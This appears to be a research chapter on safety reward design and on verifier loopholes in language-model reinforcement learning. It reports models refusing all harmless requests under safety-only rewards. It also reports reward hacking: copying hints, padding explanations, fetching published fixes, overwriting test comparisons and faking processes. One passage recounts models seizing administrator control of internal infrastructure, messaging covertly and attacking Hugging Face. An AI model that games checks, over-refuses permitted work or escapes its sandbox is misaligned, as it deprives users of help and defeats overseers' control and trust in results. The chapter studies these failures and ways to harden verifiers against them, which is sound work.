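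OpenAI's first policy trained with human safety labels earned a perfect safety score but refused every harmless request in the test set. In the reward model's safety comparisons, only a third of the harmless requests came with a refusal ranked as bad, so good refusals outnumbered bad ones three to one. These comparisons made up only 1% of the reward model's training data, but they led it to score a refusal of a harmless request almost as high as a helpful answer. OpenAI added a badly ranked refusal to every harmless request, and the next policy no longer refused everything.

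### Constitutional AI

In 2022 Anthropic replaced crowdworkers' judgments of harm with an AI's. It wrote 16 short principles, called a constitution. A model used them to criticize and rewrite its own harmful replies, and Anthropic then trained the policy on the rewritten versions.

For reinforcement learning, Anthropic gave a separate language model a prompt, two replies and one randomly chosen principle. One principle was to choose the reply that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The probability the model assigned to each reply became the label. Anthropic mixed 182,831 of these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, trained a reward model on the combined set, and trained the policy against that reward model.

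The principles were written rules, but one network interpreted them in each case and another learned to predict its judgments, so this was still preference training.

Training with written rules still produced overoptimization. Bai and colleagues found that policies trained for too long became overly harsh towards people who sent harmful prompts, or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". One policy, asked whether white people are superior, rejected the idea and then told the user that they were worthy exactly as they were. Rewording the principles to discourage overreaction helped, as did using all 16 principles instead of one. When the labelling model reasoned before choosing, it almost always gave one option a probability near 100%, and limiting its probabilities to between 40% and 60% made the replies less extreme. The researchers judged these fixes by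 reading examples and did not measure how much each one helped.

Crowdworkers rated the new policies less harmful than equally helpful policies trained on human labels, and the new policies were almost never evasive. But Anthropic had told these crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, while the workers who produced the older human labels had no such instruction. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the changed instructions.

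### Rule-Based Rewards

When a labelling model is told to pick the "less harmful" reply, its own judgment determines what counts as harm. Mu and colleagues instead broke the desired behaviour into yes/no statements called propositions, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response criticizes the user's morals". Their rules sort requests into those to refuse briefly, those to decline with empathy, and those to answer, with a separate ranking of replies for each type. For a request that the model should refuse, a short, polite refusal ranks highest, a judgmental refusal lower, and an answer with forbidden content last.

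A language model called the grader estimates the probability that each proposition is true of an answer. The total reward for an answer c to a prompt p is:

R_total(p, c) = R_rm(p, c) + w₁φ₁(p, c) + … + w_Nφ_N(p, c)

R_rm is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. Each φ is a probability calculated from the grader's output, and each w is a weight. There are 18 to 23 of these terms, depending on the type of request.

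To set the weights, the researchers had a model write four answers of different quality for each of about 6,700 prompts. They chose the weights that minimized the average of max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better)) over pairs of answers. A pair adds nothing to this average when the better answer scores at least one point higher. Fitting so few weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

In an invented example, the reward model gives a dangerous answer 2.0 and a short refusal 0.5, and the weight on forbidden content is −3. If the grader is 95% sure that the dangerous answer contains forbidden content and certain that the refusal doesn't, the dangerous answer totals −0.85 and the refusal scores higher at 0.5. If the policy finds a wording that lowers the grader's estimate to 30%, the dangerous answer's total rises to 1.1, which is higher than the refusal's.

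The reward therefore depends on how accurate the grader is. On answers the researchers had labelled by hand, a grader about the size of GPT-4 judged 93.6% of propositions correctly, compared with 74.8% for the next size down and 43.8% for the smallest. Policies trained with smaller graders refused more harmless requests.

Automatic labelling also determined each request's type, and therefore which rules applied. When the automatic label said the model should refuse outright, it matched the human label 90% of the time. In the other 10% of cases, the rules rewarded a refusal that human labellers had not called for.

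The researchers compared three policies. Team members judged answers without knowing which policy wrote them, and the grader judged answers to prompts from two public datasets. WildChat contains real conversations, and the researchers took 790 unsafe requests from it. XSTest contains harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

| Training | Safe answers, human judges | Harmless requests not refused, human judges | Safe answers, WildChat | Harmless requests not refused, XSTest |
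|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% | 99.5% |
| With human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| With Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% | 99.5% |

Human judges found that training with rules gave an over-refusal rate of 3.0%, compared with 15.3% for human labels, but 2.7% of answers were unsafe, compared with none for human labels. OpenAI's headline score combines the two measures, and the rules scored 97.1 and human labels 91.7. The policy trained only for helpfulness scored 95.8, so the WildChat results show the benefit of the rules more clearly. The grader had also supplied the training reward, but Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier from Meta, ranked the three policies in the same order on WildChat.

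These results come from light optimization, since the policy was trained on each safety prompt only once during reinforcement learning. The researchers also set the weights by hand, including one version with weights ten times larger that they called "overoptimized". Policies trained with hand-set weights could be safer, but they generally refused more harmless requests than the policy with fitted weights.

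### Judges that read the policy document

In December 2024, OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* described how the company trained its o-series reasoning models to know its safety rules directly. According to the paper, earlier methods used written specifications only to produce labels, so the policy had to infer the rules from examples. OpenAI instead put the relevant safety specification into a model's instructions and collected its reasoning and answers. It then removed the specification and trained the policy on what remained, which taught the policy to recall the rules unprompted.

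During reinforcement learning, a reward model that was given the specification scored the policy's answers. OpenAI had already used the same model to filter the training examples, so any mistake in how it applied the rules would have affected both stages. OpenAI reports that o1 resisted attempts to bypass its safeguards better than GPT-4o did and refused fewer harmless XSTest questions.

The approach still rewarded a choice between complying and refusing, which made the policy sensitive to how a request was worded. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenAI's o3 responded to two versions of a request for the electrical details needed to ignite a firework material. It answered in full when the request was phrased as an engineering problem, but refused to give the same details when the request was to "light" the material at a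 distance.

For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward to r = h × s. The safety score s, from 0 to 1, measures how well the answer follows the written policy for that kind of request, with severe violations scoring 0. The helpfulness score h, also from 0 to 1, gives credit for doing the task or for offering useful and safe alternatives. Learned reward models produce both scores from only the prompt and the final answer. The model being trained therefore can't raise its score by reciting the rules in its reasoning, though it could still try this in the answer.

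Multiplying the safety and helpfulness scores gives a bare refusal a very low reward. A refusal with a safety score of 1 and a helpfulness score of 0.1 would get 0.1, while an equally safe general overview with a helpfulness score of 0.6 would get 0.6. A complete but dangerous answer with a safety score of 0 would get 0. But a slightly unsafe answer, with scores of 0.7 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness, would get 0.63, more than the safe overview. How often this happens depends on how strictly the safety model scores borderline answers.

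Yuan and colleagues tested the change on two models that differed only in their safety training. Reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared the models' answers to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts related to illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model, and found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. These reviewers applied their own standards, so a quirk of the graders used in training can't explain the result. However, OpenAI's automatic graders found slightly more violations from the new model when users with clearly malicious intent asked about illicit activity. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were less harmful.

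### What the newest models use

OpenAI says that all GPT-5 models use this training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still reports a "safe completion rate", the share of cases in which the model's answers and actions follow OpenAI's written policies. It reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses harmless requests and adds judgmental warnings less often than GPT-5.6, and handles harmful requests more safely. Astra's training also includes stricter rules for users under 18 on subjects such as eating disorders and romantic roleplay. With preference labels, OpenAI would have needed separate comparisons for that age group.

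OpenAI also tracks "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored as well as about the task. A model that does this during safety training could aim for what the judge will accept, even when that differs from the written rule.

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a longer constitution that explains the reasons behind them. It had concluded that specific rules can work badly in situations their writers didn't foresee, though it kept a few absolute prohibitions. Claude uses the document to write training examples and rank possible responses, so the rankings still depend on a model's reading of the text. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) provides some independent support for this change. It found that training on varied example cases generalized better than relying on a fixed list of rules and reduced over-refusal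 on XSTest.

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reports very low over-refusal but some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm. It largely corrected these by changing the standing instructions in its app, and said it was working on a training fix. Separate classifiers also block requests, so users may meet refusals often even if the model itself rarely over-refuses. In September, Anthropic said the classifiers for Fable 5.1 would still block some benign uses because the model was better at hacking, although they made fewer such mistakes than Fable 5's had at launch.

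### A classifier with nothing to discourage refusals

DeepSeek used a more conventional learned reward for R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company assembled 106,000 prompts with replies labeled safe or unsafe under its guidelines, then trained a classifier to tell the two apart. The guidelines are not part of the classifier's input, so changing them would require new labels and more training. The classifier scores the model's reasoning as well as its answer.

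Each general prompt belonged to either a safety set or a helpfulness set, and only that set's reward model scored the response. A bare refusal to a safety prompt would probably earn the maximum reward, because refusing is safe and no reward on that prompt measured usefulness. Training on the helpfulness prompts pushed the model away from such refusals. DeepSeek documented reward hacking of the helpfulness model, though its preference training was short.

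The Qwen team tested what happens when a safety classifier is the only reward. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes training Qwen3-4B on harmful requests, with a reward of 1 if the classifier judged both the reasoning and the answer safe and 0 otherwise. The team then tried a combined reward. This used the score from a helpfulness reward model but held it to −5 or lower for refusals and −10 or lower for unsafe output. To avoid testing the policy with its own reward, the team used two other models to judge safety. These are the results with the policy's reasoning mode turned off:

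| Measure | Before training | Classifier only | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests refused | 12.9% | 96.6% | 5.3% |
| Safe, according to WildGuard | 64.7% | 100.0% | 98.1% |
| Safe, according to Qwen3-235B | 47.5% | 99.7% | 86.5% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard | 9.5% | 8.5% | 10.7% |

Trained with the classifier alone, the policy learned to refuse almost everything. Refusals are safe, so even a perfect judge of safety would have rewarded them. Scores for maths, coding and science barely changed, so a developer who checked only those and the safety score would have missed the problem.

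The combined reward largely fixed the refusals. Every training prompt asked for something harmful, so the policy had to learn to respond safely without simply declining. The two safety judges gave different results, with WildGuard classifying 1.9% of responses as unsafe and Qwen3-235B 13.5%. The policy may have learned to write unsafe answers that safety classifiers miss, but the judges already differed by 17 points before training, so the gap could just reflect different standards.

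### What the rules replaced

Written rules narrowed the learned proxy but did not remove it. A reward model trained on human safety labels has to infer both what the developer wants and whether an answer provides it. With written rules, the developer states what it wants, and a network only has to judge whether the answer complies. This narrower task is easier to check and repair. Mu and colleagues could measure their grader's accuracy on each proposition it judged and fix errors by rewriting its instructions, whereas they found the fault in their human labels only after training a policy.

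A policy can still exploit errors in the network that grades responses against the rules. OpenAI's designs also use another learned model to score helpfulness, because without that score or an explicit penalty, safety rules can reward empty refusals. None of these experiments shows whether a graded rule remains reliable over thousands of reinforcement learning steps.

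## How a small verifier error grows during training

If a policy is almost never right on a task, most of the answers the verifier accepts may be wrong from the start, and training can make the policy give those wrong answers nearly every time.

### Training as a filter

Lambert's formula for the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(λr) and rescales the results, where λ is 1/β and β is the penalty's weight. A weaker penalty means a larger λ and stronger optimization. With a verifier, the reward r is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one.

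Every accepted answer gets the same multiplier, so the ratio of wrong to right answers among them never changes. As λ grows, rejected answers disappear from the policy's output.

Suppose 30% of the policy's first answers are right on an easy task and 0.2% are right on a hard one. On both tasks, another 1% are wrong, but the verifier accepts them.

| λ | Easy task: right | Easy task: wrong but accepted | Easy task: total reward | Hard task: right | Hard task: wrong but accepted | Hard task: total reward |
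|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 87.1% | 2.9% | 90.0% | 3.3% | 16.3% | 19.6% |
| 5 | 95.3% | 3.2% | 98.5% | 10.7% | 53.6% | 64.3% |
| 10 | 96.8% | 3.2% | 100.0% | 16.6% | 83.0% | 99.6% |

At the end of training, the reward is at its maximum on both tasks, but about 3% of answers to the easy task and about 83% of answers to the hard one are wrong. The verifier's false positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, does not predict this difference, since it is 1.4% on the easy task and 1.0% on the hard one.

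### Where the reward stops rising

When only accepted answers remain, the original probability of each has been divided by the share of answers accepted at the start. The KL divergence from the starting policy is therefore −log(accepted share), or about 1.2 nats for the easy task and 4.4 for the hard one. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that this is the smallest divergence possible for a policy whose answers all pass. A real run can reach the same reward while moving further from the starting policy.

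Once every answer passes the verifier, the policy has no more reward to gain, but a reward model's score can keep rising as the policy moves away from its starting point. Training then keeps pushing the policy to raise that score after quality has peaked.

Under this formula, correctness never falls, because right answers grow by the same factor as the wrong answers the verifier accepts. On the hard task, correctness rises from 0.2% to about 17%. It can fall, as it does when a policy overoptimizes a reward model, only if wrong answers make up a growing share of the accepted ones.

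### What the formula leaves out

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) uses the same formula as a baseline and explains why real training departs from it. Training updates a network in small steps, often with little or no KL penalty, and these steps tend to favour whichever accepted answer is already more common. Because the same weights produce the answers to every prompt, rewarding an answer to one prompt can also make it more likely on others.

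The formula also assumes that the policy tries every possible answer and that the verifier always gives the same verdict on the same answer. In practice, a policy may never find a rare loophole, or may find it only after thousands of steps.

Li and colleagues tested the effect of shared weights on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, using a network of about 100,000 parameters. Answers had two digits, so the researchers could calculate the network's exact probability for each of the 100 possible answers. The verifier accepted the right answer and one planted wrong answer for each problem. The researchers kept its false positive rate constant and varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

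At the start of training, about 13% of the answers the verifier accepted were wrong. When the verifier accepted each wrong answer on only one of the 64 problems, this share fell to 2.5%, because training penalized the answer on the other 63. When it accepted the same wrong answer on all 64, the share ended at 16%, a rise too small to distinguish from chance. With a learning rate three times higher, the share rose by 60 percentage points in the second case but still fell in the first. Giving each problem its own copy of the network removed the difference between the two cases.

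A KL penalty pulled the policy back towards the mix of answers it started with. This hurt accuracy where training would otherwise have reduced the error. When the wrong answers were specific to single problems, a strong penalty lowered true accuracy from 98% to 82%.

### When reward rises and correctness falls

Moya and colleagues derived the condition under which correctness falls while the reward rises. Let p be the share of all answers that the verifier accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a right answer, correctness is p(1 − q), and it falls when

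p × (growth rate of q) > (1 − q) × (growth rate of p).

Correctness rises as the verifier accepts more answers and falls as the wrong share of accepted answers grows. Suppose the verifier accepts half of all answers and a fifth of those are wrong. If acceptance rises by one percentage point, correctness gains 0.8 points, and the wrong share would have to rise by 1.6 points to cancel that gain. If the verifier instead accepts 95% of answers, with the same wrong share, and acceptance rises by only 0.1 points, an increase of less than 0.1 points in the wrong share is enough. Correctness is therefore most likely to fall late in training, when the reward has almost stopped rising.

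Moya and colleagues identify two reasons why the share of wrong answers might grow. First, changes that make right answers more likely than rejected ones may do even more to raise the likelihood of wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Second, these wrong answers contribute to the training signal in proportion to their share, so training reinforces them more strongly as they become more common.

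In simulations with a simple policy, the outcome depended on the share of accepted answers that were wrong at the start. Correctness rose throughout when that share was 10%, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell from the beginning at 50%.

The researchers then trained Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the others wrong. The model first learned from examples that were 30% right, 30% copied hints and 40% rejected answers. If it had started GRPO with that mix, the filter formula would give about half right answers after training. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were right. This is the extreme case, because the researchers had taught the model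 to copy the hint and put one in every prompt.

### Seven faulty verifiers and one exact check

Arunkumar and colleagues compared several kinds of faulty verifier on a task where quality can be measured exactly. The task uses gates, which are sets of rules that allow or block an AI agent's actions based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. A policy with 4 billion parameters had to explain each decision by citing the features responsible. The features can combine in only 124,416 ways, so a program can work out which features determined any decision. The true score is high when an explanation cites those features and few others.

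The policy scored 0.731 before reinforcement learning. The researchers trained it for 150 steps against the exact check or one of seven degraded versions, then scored the trained policies on gates they had not seen. Where the table shows two scores for one verifier, they come from separate runs.

| What the verifier did | Final true score |
|---|---|
| Checked the cited features exactly | 0.838, 0.905 |
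| Checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checked only whether the relevant features were among those cited | 0.692 |
| Checked only the allow or block decision | 0.714 |
| Misread each feature 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Misread each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misread each feature 30% of the time | 0.641 |
| Used a gate with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
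| Could not tell similar features apart | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Used a language model to find the cited features | 0.865 |

Two of these verifiers did not penalize irrelevant features, and the policy learned to pad its explanations with them. Under the verifier that checked whether the cited features were sufficient, the policy cited about eight when three were enough. In one run, the verifier's score ended at 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. This overoptimization developed within 150 steps.

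The verifier that checked only the decision failed differently, because nearly every answer already contained the right decision. All the answers in a group therefore earned full reward, and the policy learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps. The verifiers with a missing rule or merged features gave wrong scores but usually ranked explanations correctly, so they did little harm.

Arunkumar and colleagues measured each verifier's selection error, the chance that it prefers the worse of two explanations. The loss in true score grew with this error and with the share of steps that gave the policy any signal. For the same selection error and signal, verifiers that scored answers too generously did 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored them too harshly. A generous verifier can reward a bad habit that the policy can learn, while a harsh one mostly fails to reward good answers.

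A second implementation with other models and settings gave a ratio of 3.2, but with an uncertainty interval from 1.0 to 10.5. The first padding-prone verifier also did much less damage there, between 0.02 and 0.10 points, compared with 0.22 originally. None of the explanations tested accounted for the difference. The evidence that generous errors do more harm is therefore stronger than the evidence for any estimate of how much more.

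### A leaky test suite that did little harm

Researchers planted or designed the errors in the experiments above, but Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors that already existed in MBPP, a public set of short Python problems with about three tests each. An extended version, MBPP+, has about 105 tests per problem. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 of the problems, using either the MBPP or the MBPP+ tests as the reward and keeping everything else the same. Zhang ran each setup five times for 400 steps with no KL penalty, and chose the main comparisons and the threshold for a meaningful difference before the runs.

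The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. The policy trained on them scored only 0.20 points worse on new problems graded with the extra tests. The statistical upper limit on the difference was 0.75 points, half the threshold Zhang had set.

The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests barely changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. This is close to what the filter formula would give. The untrained models already wrote the same wrong outputs, and the weak tests let them through. Zhang could predict on which problems this would happen by running 16 of the untrained model's programs for each problem through both sets of tests.

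The leak is also less serious than it first appears for two other reasons. Only about 48% of the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests were wrong, and many of the rest failed because the extra tests were faulty. The wrong programs also differed from one another. On the problem that produced the most of them, all 55 were different, so training had not converged on a single trick.

GRPO still reinforced only wrong code in about 12% of the groups in which any program passed, because every passing program in those groups failed the extra tests. Zhang also trained two other small models for 800 steps and again found no growth in the share of such groups, although the test on one model could have missed a moderate increase.

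### A shortcut that appeared halfway through training

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) describes a loophole that grew during training. The task gives a model descriptions of several trains, some heading east and others west, and asks for a logical rule that separates them, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The verifier checks whether the rule sorts those trains correctly, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name.

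The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps. One copy's verifier tested the rule on the original trains. The other's renamed the trains first, so an answer that only listed train names would fail. In the first run, the researchers also recorded the reward the stricter verifier would have given. The two rewards rose together until about step 250. The original verifier's reward then kept rising while the stricter verifier's levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero.

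The filter formula can't explain this late divergence, because under it the ratio of lists to real rules among accepted answers should have stayed constant. Listing was probably rare at first and became common after the policy had earned enough reward from it. True performance levelled off but did not fall, so over 500 steps this failure was milder than the decline seen with reward models.

Helff and colleagues also gave 1,000 of these tasks to finished models. GPT-5 used a shortcut on 4, GPT-5 mini at its highest reasoning setting on 83, and GPT-5 nano on 368, including 184 of the 250 hardest. GPT-4o and other models that the researchers believe were not trained against verifiers used no shortcuts. More than 90% of the shortcuts came on the harder half of the tasks. The filter formula also gives more shortcuts there, because right answers are scarcest on those tasks.

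### Accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones

Verifiers also reject some right answers. In the filter formula, these false negatives are much less harmful. If a verifier rejects half of the right answers to the easy task and accepts no wrong ones, the policy still ends up giving only right answers, but it has to move 1.9 nats instead of 1.2.

Random verifier errors are less harmful than consistent ones, whether the verifier accepts wrong answers or rejects right ones. Suppose a verifier always accepts right answers and accepts any wrong answer at random 20% of the time. A wrong answer then earns 0.2 on average and a right one earns 1, so training gradually favours right answers. If the verifier instead accepts a particular wrong answer every time, that answer also earns 1, and training does not favour the right answer over it.

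In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues tested both kinds of mistake by training models with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters on arithmetic. Random errors mostly delayed learning, as did a verifier that rejected right answers written in a common format. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, one model switched to Chinese and the other learned to insert repetitive words that fooled the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic.

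False positives did more damage when the policy could learn to trigger them. One verifier accepted any answer containing "Certainly". The policy began its answers with that word, and its accuracy stopped improving too early. Another accepted any answer containing "python", and the policy learned to write Python-style code followed by a made-up result. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a correct verifier. The "python" verifier did more damage because invented program output interferes with arithmetic, while a polite opening doesn't.

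Egashira and colleagues found that a verifier with a lower initial error rate can produce a worse policy. They compared a verifier that accepted any answer close enough to the right one with a stricter version that accepted near misses on only one side. The stricter version accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but it probably taught the policy to guess consistently too high or too low.

False negatives still harm training. Gupta and Joshi report that fixing a maths checker's false negatives raised a policy's final score from 51.8 to 54.5. They also describe a coding experiment with two verifiers that had the same difference between the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers accepted. The policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors. Arunkumar and colleagues cite a maths experiment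 in which random false negatives did more damage than random false positives. The case against false positives is therefore strongest for those a policy can learn to trigger.

### From small models to frontier runs

In the experiments by Moya, Arunkumar, Zhang, Helff and their colleagues, the training reward overstated the policy's performance. True performance fell in Moya's and Arunkumar's experiments, levelled off in Helff's and was almost unaffected in Zhang's. The kind of loophole may explain the difference. Copying the hint, padding an explanation and listing trains work on every prompt of their kind, while each weak MBPP test lets through errors specific to one problem. Li and colleagues suggest this explanation for similar disagreements between earlier studies, but they have not tested it on full-size language models.

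These training runs were far smaller than R1-Zero's. None lasted more than 800 steps or used a policy with more than 7 billion parameters. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and few policies had more than 32 billion parameters.

Verifier errors could affect a larger policy less or more than a smaller one. A larger policy gets more answers right, so by the filter formula fewer of its accepted answers are wrong, and GPT-5 did use far fewer shortcuts than its smaller versions. But each time developers replace mastered tasks with harder ones, the policy gets more answers wrong again. A stronger policy can also find loopholes that a weaker one can't, and its mistakes may be harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier, used without reference answers, that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one.

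Longer training also gives a policy more time to find a loophole. If Helff and colleagues had stopped at step 200, their weak verifier would have looked sound. They found no shortcuts in the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, but 13 in Olmo 3.1, which had more of the same kind of reinforcement learning.

Zhang's reassuring result is further limited because the policies in that study could only write short functions. The Qwen team's coding agents could also edit tests and look up published fixes. These methods work across many tasks, so they are more like the universal wrong answer in Li and colleagues' experiment than a gap in one problem's tests.

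## Whether verifier loopholes can be patched

A loophole that works on many tasks can do a lot of damage in training, but a single repair may close it on all of them. If developers can keep finding and closing loopholes, verifiers have an advantage over reward models that error rates on a fixed test don't show.

### Why verifiers might be easier to repair

*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a loophole that was easy to patch. The official copies of SWE-bench tasks still contained changes made after the bug report, including the fix. In a trial run with Qwen3-32B, the policy learned to look up these fixes with commands such as "git log --all", which lists changes from every branch of a project. SWE-bench's maintainers corrected the copies. Xiaomi's developers applied the same correction to their own training tasks and, after repeated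 checks, saw no further reward hacking.

This fault was discrete because the later changes were either in the repository or not. Anyone could reproduce it by running the command, find the cause in the files, and run the command again to confirm the repair. Deleting the later changes didn't affect the score of an honest fix. The repair also worked for a second team training a different model.

A reward model's errors are harder to isolate. When MiniMax's reward model favoured long replies, the bias lay in the network's weights rather than in a line of code. The same weights held everything else the network had learned about good replies, so correcting some scores could change others. MiniMax also couldn't confirm a fix in advance, because its first corrections often failed once a policy trained against the reward model.

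The Qwen team relies heavily on tests, but it also had feedback from engineers who used its coding assistant. *The Verification Horizon* explains that the team decided against training a reward model on this feedback because it expected a policy to exploit the gap between the model's scores and what the engineers wanted. Instead, an AI judge labelled about 536,000 exchanges according to whether the engineer seemed satisfied, and the team trained the policy directly on the labelled conversations.

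Reward models can sometimes be patched too. OpenAI repaired its safety reward model by adding badly ranked refusals to the training data. Many verifiers also contain a learned judge with errors as diffuse as a reward model's, although Gaia2's developers stopped the exploit they had seen by adding a style check. The argument that loopholes can be patched is therefore strongest for mechanical verifiers.

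### New routes after each fix

Developers usually discover a loophole because a policy has already used it. *Maco-RL* (2026), on training agents across several kinds of task, reports three ways models copied existing answers instead of writing code. On one task, the model found the fix in the project's history. On another, it copied the finished function from a folder of build files, and on a third it recovered the code from a duplicate source folder. The developers removed these sources and protected the test files from changes. Each leak was easy to close once they had seen it in the training or evaluation records.

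According to *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), the Qwen team had to patch loopholes more than once. It began with the standard protections, which remove a repository's other branches, its version labels and its link to the online original. Later in training, the policy found new routes to the same information by reconnecting the repository to GitHub or downloading the project again with other tools. The team couldn't cut off the internet, because the policy needed it to install software and read documentation. Instead, the team blocked any command that combined the project's web address with a download tool, and told the policy why the command had failed. After reading records of the policy's attempts, the team concluded that it had "effectively eliminated" the hacking.

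Within months, the same team found another model fetching published fixes and searching the web for them during training. That model may have trained under different protections, so this doesn't show that a model got around the blocker, only that closing the loophole in one run didn't keep it closed in the next.

In a more serious case, Rogero describes how OpenAI's models exploited an internal software management system for more than two months. They first used it to pass messages and later gained administrator control. OpenAI discovered this only when the system crashed in early July 2026. It revoked the models' access, patched the weaknesses and continued training. Days later, the models found another way to communicate through the same system, and soon afterwards they reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and benchmarks. The weakness was in the infrastructure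 around the training tasks, not in a verifier, so this case is only indirect evidence about whether verifier loopholes can be patched.

One task can also contain several unrelated loopholes, so blocking one leaves the others open. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), Zeng, Zhong and colleagues had three leading models look for shortcuts in 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks, without access to the verifiers' code. The models found exploits in 409 tasks, including 47 of the 89 they tried from Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark. One task required an agent to set up a virtual display that supported three screen sizes. Agents passed by installing empty packages with the right names, by starting a fake process, or by replacing the program that reports the screen sizes with a script that printed the expected text.

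Other exploits in the audit came from requirements nobody had written into the verifier. One task involved a script for copying disk images. An agent replaced the copying step with a link, so two file names pointed to the same data. The verifier checked that the second file existed and had the same contents, but not that it was an independent copy. A developer could add that condition after seeing the trick, but would have had little reason to think of it before.

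The Qwen team argues more broadly that people often can't state everything they want until they see a result that violates it, and that reward hacking is "not a bug that can be patched". The second claim is too strong for individual loopholes, which developers do close. It is more plausible for the set of all loopholes in a large collection of tasks, because that set depends on what the current policy can find.

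### Hardening a verifier in advance

Developers could avoid some of this by securing a verifier before training a policy on it. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, measured how much ordinary precautions help. The benchmark gives agents multi-step jobs such as analysing logs and building data pipelines. One job required searching a 50-megabyte log for matching records, which takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 instead found a hidden file containing the answers and copied them, using two calls.

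Thaman ran 13 models on an ordinary version of the benchmark and on a hardened one, which gave agents access to fewer files, checked each step, randomized intermediate results and protected the grader's files. Exploits fell from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, a drop of about 88%, while task success hardly changed (83.2% and 82.8%). The most effective single measure, protecting the grader and tightening what it accepted, cut exploits by 41.5%, so the precautions worked much better together than any one did alone.

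The 0.8% figure is a lower bound, because the fixed rules used to identify exploits could miss unfamiliar ones. Thaman expects hardening to bring diminishing returns as models improve, unless developers keep updating it. The models tested were also already finished and had never trained on the hardened tasks.

Models also exploit loopholes more often when tasks are harder. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks without adding new ways to cheat, and the exploit rate rose for every model, from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3. The increase for Sonnet alone could be chance, but the pattern across 13 models is unlikely to be. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that adding easier problems during training reduced hacking. This fits the filter formula, since a policy that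 can often solve a task honestly has less to gain from a loophole. But developers who want a more capable policy can't keep its tasks easy.

Zeng and colleagues automated the search for loopholes. Their system moves the verifier into a separate sandbox and copies over only the files that the task requires the agent to produce. A model that can read the verifier's code then tries to earn full reward without doing the task. If it succeeds, another model rewrites the verifier or narrows the list of copied files. The system accepts a repair only if a review finds the task unchanged, known honest solutions still pass, and a fresh agent can still solve the task.

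The researchers ran up to 15 rounds on 102 Terminal Bench tasks, using a fairly weak model, GPT-5.6 Luna, for the repairs. They then had stronger models attack the results. These are the success rates per attempt for Claude Opus 5:

| State of the verifier | Honest attempts | Attacks with no extra help | Attacks guided by published exploits | Attacks by a model that can read the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
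| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| In a separate sandbox | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| After the repair rounds | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

Weaker models can therefore make a verifier much harder for a stronger model to exploit, but they can't make it secure against an attacker that can read its code. More than half of the improvement in the last column came in the first two repair rounds. On one programming task, the attacker disabled the function that compared results. The repairing model wrote a new comparison function, and the attacker overwrote that too. After another repair, the attacker made up answers for the test cases, skipped tests and ended the run early. Opus 5 later attacked the final version of the verifier three times and failed each time.

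Repairs can also make a verifier worse. Without the checks on each repair, the success rate for attackers that could read the code fell further, to 57.5%, but the honest success rate dropped to 71.2% because the verifier had started rejecting good work. Such rejections deprive a training run of useful reward.

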